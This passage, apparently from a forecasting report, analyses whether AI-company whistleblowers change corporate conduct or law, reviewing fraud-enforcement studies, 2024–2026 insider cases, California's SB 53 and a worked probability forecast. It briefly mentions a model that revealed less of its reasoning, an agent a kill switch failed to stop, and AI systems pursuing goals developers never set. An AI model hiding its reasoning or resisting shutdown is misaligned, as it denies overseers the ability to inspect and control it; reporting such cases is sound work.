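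The researchers then compared enforcement actions with and without a whistleblower, allowing for differences between the companies and in the seriousness of the violations. When there was a whistleblower, the company was 8.5 per cent more likely to face a financial penalty, and employees were 6.6 per cent more likely to face criminal sanctions. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives the estimated size of the penalties.

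| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Worse frauds probably attract both more whistleblowers and larger penalties, so the comparison could overstate whistleblowers' effect on penalties. Suppose regulators fine 50 companies $40 million each for serious frauds and another 50 $5 million each for minor ones. If whistleblowers appear in 60 per cent of the serious cases and 10 per cent of the minor ones, the average fine is $35 million with a whistleblower and about $16 million without one, even if no whistleblower affected any fine. Adjusting for seriousness removes this bias only as far as researchers can measure seriousness. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial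 Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), reweighted the cases to make the two groups more alike and still found a large difference, but reweighting has the same limit.

Kuvvet (2019), in *Are a few huge outcomes distorting financial misconduct research?*, objected that the largest 1 per cent of outcomes, 11 of 1,133 enforcement actions, drive the results. One penalty of $3 billion among 148 cases would raise a simple average by about $20 million, nearly the whole difference in the first row of the table. He also found it unclear how the researchers had decided which cases involved a whistleblower. The researchers replied in *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"* that extreme cases alone did not explain their findings and that he had misunderstood how they identified whistleblowers. They had already warned readers to treat the dollar estimates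 with caution. The evidence is therefore more credible on the direction of the effect than on its size.

Even if the effect is real, we can learn little from it about how investigations start, because in 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower (91 per cent), the person came forward after an inquiry had begun. The study also includes only cases that ended in enforcement. Its results assume that a regulator understood the matter, a rule existed, officials could compel documents, and nobody had to act before a deadline.

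At AI companies, the nearest equivalent is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state can already demand documents in that case. An employee who told the state's lawyers which ones to ask for would be doing what most whistleblowers in the study did. An employee who reports a hazard that nobody is investigating has much less reason to expect a similar effect. The 2015 version also found that enforcement took about 10 months longer in total when a whistleblower was involved. Ten extra months matter little for an old fraud, but an AI company could release several models in that time.

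### Companies after an allegation

A report might change a company's conduct even if it never leads to a penalty. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies whose employees had complained to OSHA with similar companies that had no known complaint. The sample included 317 large listed companies with complaints between 2003 and 2010 (Newswise, *Whistleblowers make a difference*). After the complaints, these companies misreported their accounts less and avoided tax less aggressively than the comparison companies, and the difference lasted for at least two more years. Wilde suggests that managers expected the SEC to look more closely.

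POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the companies with complaints had been significantly more likely to misreport beforehand, so some of the improvement could be a return to normal. Suppose every company misreports in one year out of five, at random, and employees complain only in those years. Every company with a complaint would have misreported that year, but only a fifth would misreport the next year, even if complaints had no effect.

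The sample also leaves out employees who reported misconduct and suffered no retaliation, and those who suffered retaliation but never complained about it. Companies that listened to a whistleblower and fixed the problem are mostly missing, and some may be among the comparison companies, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

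Wilde's explanation assumes that the company fears a regulator that can impose serious penalties. This is true of Anthropic, Google and Meta when they report their accounts to investors, but it is less clear that it is true of a company that skips a safety test, because nobody has measured whether an AI company tests more carefully after an employee complains.

### The end of OpenAI's exit terms

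OpenAI's retreat from its exit agreements is the clearest case of AI insiders changing a company's conduct. It came within days of the press reports and addressed the clause that Kokotajlo and reporters had exposed. No regulator, lawsuit or accident had drawn attention to it before then.

OpenAI might have changed the terms even without the publicity. Altman said at the time that the company had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. But the revision would then have started around the time Kokotajlo left, so it may have been a response to him. Without the publicity, OpenAI could also have changed the terms only for employees who left later and kept former employees bound by the old ones.

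This disclosure succeeded even though it met few of the conditions a regulator would need. Anyone could read and understand the documents. OpenAI gave up very little by fixing the problem, and the people the clause harmed included its own staff, whom it wanted to keep. A disclosure about a hazard whose repair would delay a major release would have none of these advantages.

### From the 2024 warnings to two whistleblower proposals

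The path from the 2024 warnings to California's SB 53 has more steps, and the evidence for them is weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI in September 2024, a few months after Kokotajlo's disclosure and the Right to Warn letter. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, endorsed whistleblower protection in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that autumn.

The timing is consistent with these insiders having influenced SB 53, but they may only have strengthened the case for a whistleblower provision that legislators would probably have included anyway. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, before any of these insiders went public. The version that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 already protected whistleblowers. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing both SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower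 Protection Act, but elsewhere on the same page describes the direct link to policy as unknown.

The link between insiders' reports and the federal bill is somewhat stronger. Its sponsor, Senator Grassley, wrote to Altman in August 2024 about OpenAI's agreements with employees, and the bill would void contract terms that waive a whistleblower's rights, which looks like a response to those agreements. However, Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws since the 1980s and might have turned to AI without any scandal. The bill has not passed, so any effect the insiders have had on it is so far limited to its text.

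### The summer and autumn of 2026

Insiders' warnings came closest to causing a political crisis in September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill after a decade of hearings had failed to, but the order of events makes that hard to accept.

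| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft bill with safety testing, audits and whistleblower protection |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an intruder broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility, and Senator Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release |
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
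| 28 July | AI employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Newsom signs a law on AI auditors, and OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators wider access |

The employees' letter of 28 July cannot have caused the June draft, the two July bills in the table or the White House's draft of its voluntary safety standards, because all of them came before it. The two bills followed the Hugging Face disclosure, and the White House had sent its draft to AI companies by 27 July. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes the June draft, and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the July dates.

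The senators' bill probably began earlier too. Senator Ted Cruz said after the resignation that he was working on it with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in late July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). California's legislature had already passed its auditor law. The resignation can therefore have affected little more than Newsom's signing of the law and OpenAI's public support.

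The resignation did draw more attention. The Korea Times describes a broader reaction than earlier statements by AI staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates on AI. TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı* reports that House members asked the Speaker to cancel a recess until Congress had passed AI measures. Many lawmakers used Coxon to argue for what they already wanted. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Lieu calling Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing the kill switch bill. Mint's *'They want to slow down'* reports, however, that Coxon expected a kill switch to become obsolete and thought Congress should let the companies regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules.

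The Hugging Face incident also makes it hard to separate the insiders' influence from other causes. The hack preceded the July letter, and KJZZ reports that it contributed to Coxon's resignation. If one event causes both the warnings and the bills, the bills will follow the warnings even if lawmakers ignore every insider. The incident would have become public without any employee reporting it, because the victim disclosed it.

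Companies changed policy faster than Congress did. Altman promised outside evaluators wider access four days after the resignation, but Anthropic had just made a similar promise, and critics had already complained about how little of the Hugging Face records METR saw. The resignation may have affected the timing of Altman's promise more than its content, and the programme that followed was narrower than promised.

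New York City Council members were already considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), so Coxon's testimony changed who spoke at the hearing but did not prompt the bills.

By 1 December Congress had passed none of the federal bills. Lau and colleagues reported in their November roundup that House members had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and that Trahan was rewriting her bill to require more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The audits relate closely to Coxon's main worry. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, so politicians had other reasons to act.

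Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 30 per cent chance of passing a frontier AI law by the end of 2027 without the insiders' warnings and a 35 per cent chance with them. The warnings would then have an impact of 5 percentage points, however often the bill's sponsors quoted Coxon. That could still matter a great deal if the law is important.

### Specific facts and general warnings

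Companies have changed their conduct more often in response to specific facts than to general warnings. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms. Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. Microsoft updated some safety features after Shane Jones went public about its image generator. In each case, an outsider could see the problem without technical knowledge, and the company could fix it cheaply.

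Disclosing facts does not always change what a company does. The 2025 disclosure that OpenAI had shortened its safety evaluations led to no known reversal. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the report that the model revealed less of its reasoning. Both disclosures concerned technical matters that broke no clear rule and would have been expensive to correct.

AIWI found that some company-level change followed each of its six named cases. But it probably favoured cases in which something happened, so forecasters can't use the figure to estimate how often disclosures succeed.

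General warnings have mostly affected what lawmakers discuss. No enacted law clearly depends on them, although they helped create the climate that contributed to SB 53. The strongest example from outside frontier AI mixes influence on debate with influence on legislation. AIWI credits the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents in 2021, with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had already proposed the EU act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its act in May 2021, so Haugen could have changed their content or speed but not started them.

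Disclosures therefore seem to change law when a relevant bill already exists. An AI insider who discloses a specific fact is most likely to affect a law shortly before legislators settle its text.

### When the fear of exposure restrains a company

Whistleblowing may matter most as a deterrent, because a company that expects its employees to report a skipped test may run the test. The evidence for deterrence is again about fraud. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Lee estimated the effect by comparing companies as American states adopted False Claims Acts in different years between 1987 and 2010. These acts let employees earn a reward for reporting accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The threat of such reports reduced the probability of accounting fraud at exposed companies by 7 per cent compared with other companies.

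When the SEC began offering its own rewards in 2011, fraud fell more sharply at companies that state laws had not already affected, as we would expect if the threat of being reported caused the fall. Berger and Lee (2022) published a study using the same comparison, *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* This comparison is stronger evidence than Wilde's because a company doesn't choose when a state passes a law.

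These companies faced large penalties and had employees with a financial reason to report, but neither is true of AI companies under SB 53. Suppose skipping a safety test would save a company $50 million by allowing an earlier release. If 25 people know, the chance of exposure is 40 per cent by the earlier estimate. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is then at most $0.4 million. The company would be better off running the test only if exposure cost it more than $125 million in total. If only five people know, the chance of exposure falls to 10 per cent and that threshold rises to $500 million.

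Fines can't reach those figures, but even a small fall in Anthropic's share price would exceed them. Exposure could also bring a lawsuit, drive away researchers or persuade legislators to pass stricter rules. Deterrence without penalties therefore depends on investors, staff and politicians caring about the breach. It should be stronger for a listed company and for one that has staked its reputation on safety, and weaker for problems that outsiders don't understand.

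OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that fear of exposure is often not enough to make a company behave properly. OpenAI kept quiet about the DseWiki incident although its own employees knew about it. Koch and his co-authors point out that it also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But nobody can list the cases in which fear worked, because the company then behaved properly and there was nothing to disclose.

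### What disclosure can damage

Leaked secrets could help rivals, foreign governments or people who want to build weapons. Senators worried about this introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders and model theft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. No whistleblower in the public AI cases published dangerous technical instructions or model weights. The leak about Astra's reasoning came closest to exposing a valuable method, though it also concerned a safety problem. Tighter control of insiders could prevent theft but also make whistleblowers easier to identify.

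Mistaken alarms are better documented. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30 per cent of a sample of False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement, and they warned that rewards may trigger many allegations without merit. The other 70 per cent were not all mistaken, since a true claim can fail for lack of proof. The figure also does not apply directly to AI employees, who are offered no reward for reporting.

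But AI employees have weaker evidence. Suppose testers compare 20 new models with their predecessors and only two are more dangerous. If the tests catch both, and 13 per cent of the other 18 look alarming by chance, as in the earlier pathogen example, there will be about 2.3 false alarms and 2 true ones. A company can easily settle most of these by repeating the test, but a journalist can't, and officials who receive several false alarms may pay less attention to the next report.

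Companies may also respond to disclosures by writing less down. A tester who knows that her notes could appear in a newspaper might raise her doubts by phone instead, leaving no record for colleagues or a regulator to check later. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Facebook had restricted access to some internal discussion groups on safety after Haugen's disclosures. This limited who could read the company's records, but it does not show that staff wrote less. At OpenAI, some of the dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages, though nobody has suggested that they did so because of earlier whistleblowing.

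Call, Martin and colleagues found that whistleblowers are associated with heavier penalties. This finding applies to frontier AI companies that mislead investors, though the size of the association is uncertain even for fraud. It is unlikely to apply to lawful hazards, because no one who receives a report about them has both enforcement power and a rule to enforce. It may apply to California's case against OpenAI, because an inquiry has already begun.

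Wilde's result and Lee's 7 per cent probably carry over to the accounts of listed AI companies, though the size of the effects will differ. No one has tested whether the fear of exposure makes any AI company test its models more carefully, and small penalties give little reason to expect a large effect. For now, a forecaster should expect reports to change a company's conduct fairly often when they reveal a specific fact that outsiders can understand about a problem that is cheap to fix, but rarely when they give a technical warning about a lawful release.

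## A worked forecast

Two invented cases test how much a forecaster can learn from the reporting chain. In case A, a company in California publishes a safety framework, skips one of the tests it promised and hides the omission. Twenty-five of its employees know about the omission. In case B, a company releases a model that some of its testers consider dangerous. The release breaks no rule, and 200 employees know the test results behind the decision.

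Both cases have rough parallels in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Outsiders could notice those documents were missing because the company had promised to make them public, but only an insider could reveal the skipped test in case A. Case B resembles the November disputes described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), in which some researchers thought people would always be able to control the models, while others wanted to halt all new training. Colleagues who disagree that much will also disagree about whether a release is worth reporting.

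### Inputs

The forecast covers only reports made outside the company. It multiplies four inputs to get the chance that any one person who knows will make such a report. The two multipliers compare AI employees with federal employees in 2010, so a value of 1 means that AI employees are as afraid, or as protected, as federal employees were.

| Input | Case A: low / central / high | Case B: low / central / high | Basis |
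|---|---|---|---|
| People who know | 25 | 200 | Assumption |
| Share who judge it reportable | 30 / 60 / 90% | 10 / 20 / 40% | Assumption, guided by the invoice and pathogen examples |
| Share of those who would report outside | 1.8 / 4 / 6.2% | 1.8 / 4 / 6.2% | Federal survey; 4% is the midpoint |
| Multiplier for fear of being identified | 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.8 / 1 | Assumption, guided by suspect pools and unvested shares |
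| Multiplier for legal coverage | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1 | 0.4 / 0.7 / 1 | Assumption, guided by California law |
| Chance that the group's climate allows any outside report | 20 / 50 / 100% | 20 / 50 / 100% | Assumption |
| Chance that a report reaches someone able to act | 40 / 70 / 90% | 30 / 50 / 80% | Assumption |
| Chance that the recipient then acts | 10 / 30 / 60% | 2 / 5 / 15% | Assumption; 30% matches the share of sampled False Claims Act suits that settled |

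Legal coverage is high in case A because California protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. It is slightly below 1 because enforcement is weak. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the state can fine an employer only $10,000 per violation for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. The low value allows for the possibility that Congress overrides state law. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

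In case B, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this to cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An employee has to decide whether to report before any court has settled the question.

The climate input reflects how colleagues influence one another. At the central value, nobody in half of all groups would ever go outside the company, and people in the other half are twice as likely to do so as the average. The 25 employees in case A share one team, while the 200 in case B share a company-wide climate, which a single event can affect. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of them, Jasmine Wang, told those still there that "you could be next", Engadget reports.

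A recipient is much more likely to act in case A than in case B. California's Attorney General can investigate a broken law. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company about seven weeks later. LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene in a lawful release. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the risks of such a release.

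### Results

In case A, the central values give each of the 25 people about a 1.1 per cent chance of reporting externally:

**0.6 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0108**

In the half of groups where people would go outside at all, the chance doubles to 2.16 per cent, so:

**chance of at least one external report = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9784²⁵) = 21%**

**chance of an effective one = 0.21 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4%**

A report is effective here if a recipient acts on it. The second calculation assumes that all reports of the same matter would get the same response. For case B, the same steps give each person a 0.45 per cent chance of reporting externally.

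| | Every input low | Central | Every input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: at least one external report | 2% | 21% | 76% |
| Case A: an effective one | 0.1% | 4% | 41% |
| Case B: at least one external report | 6% | 42% | 99% |
| Case B: an effective one | 0.04% | 1% | 12% |

The risky release is twice as likely as the hidden breach to produce an external report, because eight times as many people know about it, but only about a quarter as likely to produce an effective one. The outer columns are extremes, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but they show how quickly errors multiply in a chain of estimates.

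If knowing that others could report cut each person's willingness by two-thirds, as in Choo and colleagues' experiment with two insiders, the chance of an external report would fall to 8 per cent in case A and 23 per cent in case B. If the 200 people in case B instead worked in four teams of 50, each with its own climate, the chance would rise from 42 to 55 per cent.

Most external reports never become public, so the 42 per cent may look high to anyone who has followed the news. Assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic have made ten releases like case B since 2024, the central values imply about nine external reports. If a tenth of those went to the press, as among federal employees, there would be about one news story. Two stories roughly fit, one on OpenAI's shortened safety evaluations and one on Astra's hidden reasoning. The estimate is therefore not obviously wrong, but two stories are too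 few to confirm it.

Managers would almost certainly hear about both cases. The surveys' internal reporting rates imply 5 to 10 internal reports in case A and 13 to 26 in case B. If managers responded by running the skipped test or delaying the release, fewer employees would report externally, and the external estimates would be too high. But managers might not always respond this way. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which employees wrote that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing.

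### Which inputs matter most

The next table moves one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. It lists the inputs in order of their effect on the chance of an effective report in case A.

| Input changed | A: any external report | A: effective report | B: any external report | B: effective report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient acts | 21% | 1.5–8.8% | 42% | 0.4–3.1% |
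| Fear of being identified | 12–33% | 2.5–7.0% | 34–45% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Share who would report outside | 11–29% | 2.3–6.0% | 28–47% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Share who judge it reportable | 12–28% | 2.5–5.9% | 30–49% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Report reaches someone able to act | 21% | 2.5–5.7% | 42% | 0.6–1.7% |
| Shared climate | 15–24% | 3.2–5.0% | 20–59% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Legal coverage | 17–23% | 3.6–4.8% | 32–46% | 0.8–1.2% |

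In both cases, effective reports depend most on the recipient's capacity to act. Whether anyone reports depends mainly on fear of identification in case A, where the employer has only 25 suspects, and on the shared climate in case B. With 200 witnesses, somebody will probably report if the climate allows it, so the climate limits how likely a report is.

Legal coverage ranks last in case A because the law already protects those employees fairly well. In case B, full coverage would raise the chance of an external report from 42 to 46 per cent, but the chance of an effective one would stay at about 1 per cent. A law that protected reports of dangers that break no law would do much more if it also gave an agency the power to act on them.

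This ranking depends partly on how wide the assumed ranges are, so doubling each input is a fairer comparison. Doubling the chance that the recipient acts always doubles the chance of an effective report, but doubling the share who judge a matter reportable in case B, from 20 to 40 per cent, raises the chance of an external report by only about a sixth. This is because in half of companies nobody would report externally, however many people were worried.

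The calculation probably still understates the recipient's importance. At least 40 per cent of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report, so an agency known to act would receive more reports and make better use of them.

### Predictions for 2027

The probabilities below are judgements that start from the calculations and from what AI insiders did between 2024 and 2026. "The five companies" are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

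| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| California makes public, by 30 June 2027, the number of employee reports in its first annual report | 60% |
| If it does, the number is zero | 40% |
| If it does, the number is between 1 and 5 | 40% |
| If it does, the number is above 5 | 20% |
| An insider at OpenAI makes a specific hidden fact public during 2027 | 90% |
| The same at xAI | 85% |
| The same at Anthropic | 80% |
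| The same at Meta | 75% |
| The same at Google DeepMind | 55% |
| A current employee of one of the five companies does so under their own name | 15% |
| A US court rules for the first time on a claim that one of the five companies retaliated against an employee over a safety concern | 10% |
| One of the five companies publishes how many internal reports it received | 15% |

The first California report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It goes to the governor and the legislature, so the public may have to wait for it. SB 53 bars the Attorney General from including anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only one or two people reported, he might decide that even giving the number would do so.

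If ten cases like A and ten like B arose in California in 2026, the central values would give about 12 external reports. If a quarter of those went to law enforcement, and a quarter of that group came from staff whom the section covers, the expected count would be 0.7 and the chance of zero about 48 per cent. The Attorney General's Office has publicly asked anyone with information about AI cybersecurity incidents to come forward, which should raise the count. However, the Attorney General's report covers only submissions that he has already reviewed. Some employees may also not have known that the law applied to their company. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

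The estimates for individual companies are based on how often insiders have disclosed specific facts. Averaging each company's rate with the combined rate, and assuming constant headcounts, gives an expected 3.5 disclosures at OpenAI in 2027 and 2.2 at Anthropic. If disclosures arrived independently, the chance of at least one would be 97 per cent at OpenAI and 89 per cent at Anthropic. The table gives lower probabilities because disclosures tend to come in bursts separated by quiet periods. The figure for xAI is based on AIWI's five anonymous cases in a single year, and the figures for Meta and Google DeepMind are closer to guesses.

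Recent events also make disclosures in early 2027 more likely. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so an employee who learned something troubling about the Hugging Face attack would probably speak up by the summer.

The forecast needs a rule for what counts as a specific fact, because several well-publicised statements would fail it. Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon's testimony that companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never set. That testimony would fail because it was an expert's opinion about the whole industry. A harder case is the essay David Robinson, an OpenAI safety manager, wrote for The Atlantic criticising the company after he resigned in October. He cited the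 Hugging Face hack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The essay would count only if it revealed something about those incidents that outsiders did not already know.

Between 2024 and late 2026, nobody at the five companies publicly revealed a specific hidden fact under their own name while still employed there. Adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years, as in the earlier estimate of dismissal risk, gives a probability of 1 in 5 for a single year. The October dismissals are a reason to lower that a little. But at least 77 per cent of the famous whistleblowers reported while still employed, so such a case would not be strange.

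A court could rule quickly if a suitable case arose. Under SB 53 an employee can ask for a temporary injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. But if we assume a 50 per cent chance that someone sues early enough, a 50 per cent chance that the case avoids arbitration and settlement, and a 40 per cent chance of a ruling before the end of the year, the overall chance of such a ruling is 10 per cent. A final judgment in 2027 is much less likely, perhaps 2 per cent. The three dismissed researchers might struggle to use this section because they deny having disclosed secrets. Their disputed contacts were also with outside safety groups, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to them.

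These predictions leave out signatures on open letters, so anyone comparing the probabilities with a question on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus should first check whether the question counts such signatures.

### Data that would correct the forecast

The most useful missing evidence is a survey of employees who had a concern and didn't raise it. The survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University comes closest. It is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, and has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute second part. It covers employees' awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI intends to publish a report but did not appear to have released any results by early December 2026.

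AIWI has to check that respondents really work at these companies without learning who they are. It recruits through channels that give a first indication of whether someone is genuine, and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form and removes contradictory answers at the end. These checks should stop most outsiders, but someone who recently left a company could probably pass them. Because AIWI doesn't use cookies or IP addresses, it is also hard to stop one person from answering twice. On the survey page, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also explains that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee might notice the contradiction and decide not to take part.

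The larger problem is self-selection, since people choose whether to answer. Suppose that 200 employees saw a hazard and 20 of them reported it, an uptake of 10 per cent. If half of the 20 answer the survey but only a tenth of the other 180 do, there will be 10 reporters among 28 respondents, and the estimated uptake will be 36 per cent. The bias could also run the other way. If people who reported confidentially avoid the survey because it might expose them, and only one of the 20 answers, the estimate will be 5 per cent.

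The first bias seems more likely, because people who care about whistleblowing have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey from a group that campaigns on it. Employees who have seen a hazard are also more likely to answer, so the survey would probably overstate how common hazards are. Fear may keep others from answering. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees, who may now be wary of anything from AIWI.

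AIWI could estimate self-selection bias by comparing volunteers' answers with those of a randomly invited sample of employees. The survey is unlikely to show whether one company's staff report more than another's, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI does not compare companies. The survey would be most useful for explaining why people stay silent.

Usage figures from the companies would avoid self-selection. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign text, asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then report on how their whistleblowing systems perform and what results they produce. Large developers in California should already have some of this information, because SB 53 requires quarterly summaries for officers and directors. For the forecast, companies would need to publish the number of reports about model safety, the share that led to a change and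 the time each took.

The state's official counts will be available first. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Comparing the number of incidents with the number of employee reports would give a rough first idea of how often staff come forward when something has gone wrong, although the two counts may cover different events.

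A first employee count of zero should change the forecast very little. The central values give a 48 per cent chance of zero, and the chance would still be 23 per cent if employees were twice as willing to report. A count above 20 would be much more informative, because it would be almost impossible if the expected count were really 0.7. The most likely explanations would be that the law covers many more staff than assumed, or that AI employees go to the authorities far more readily than federal employees did.
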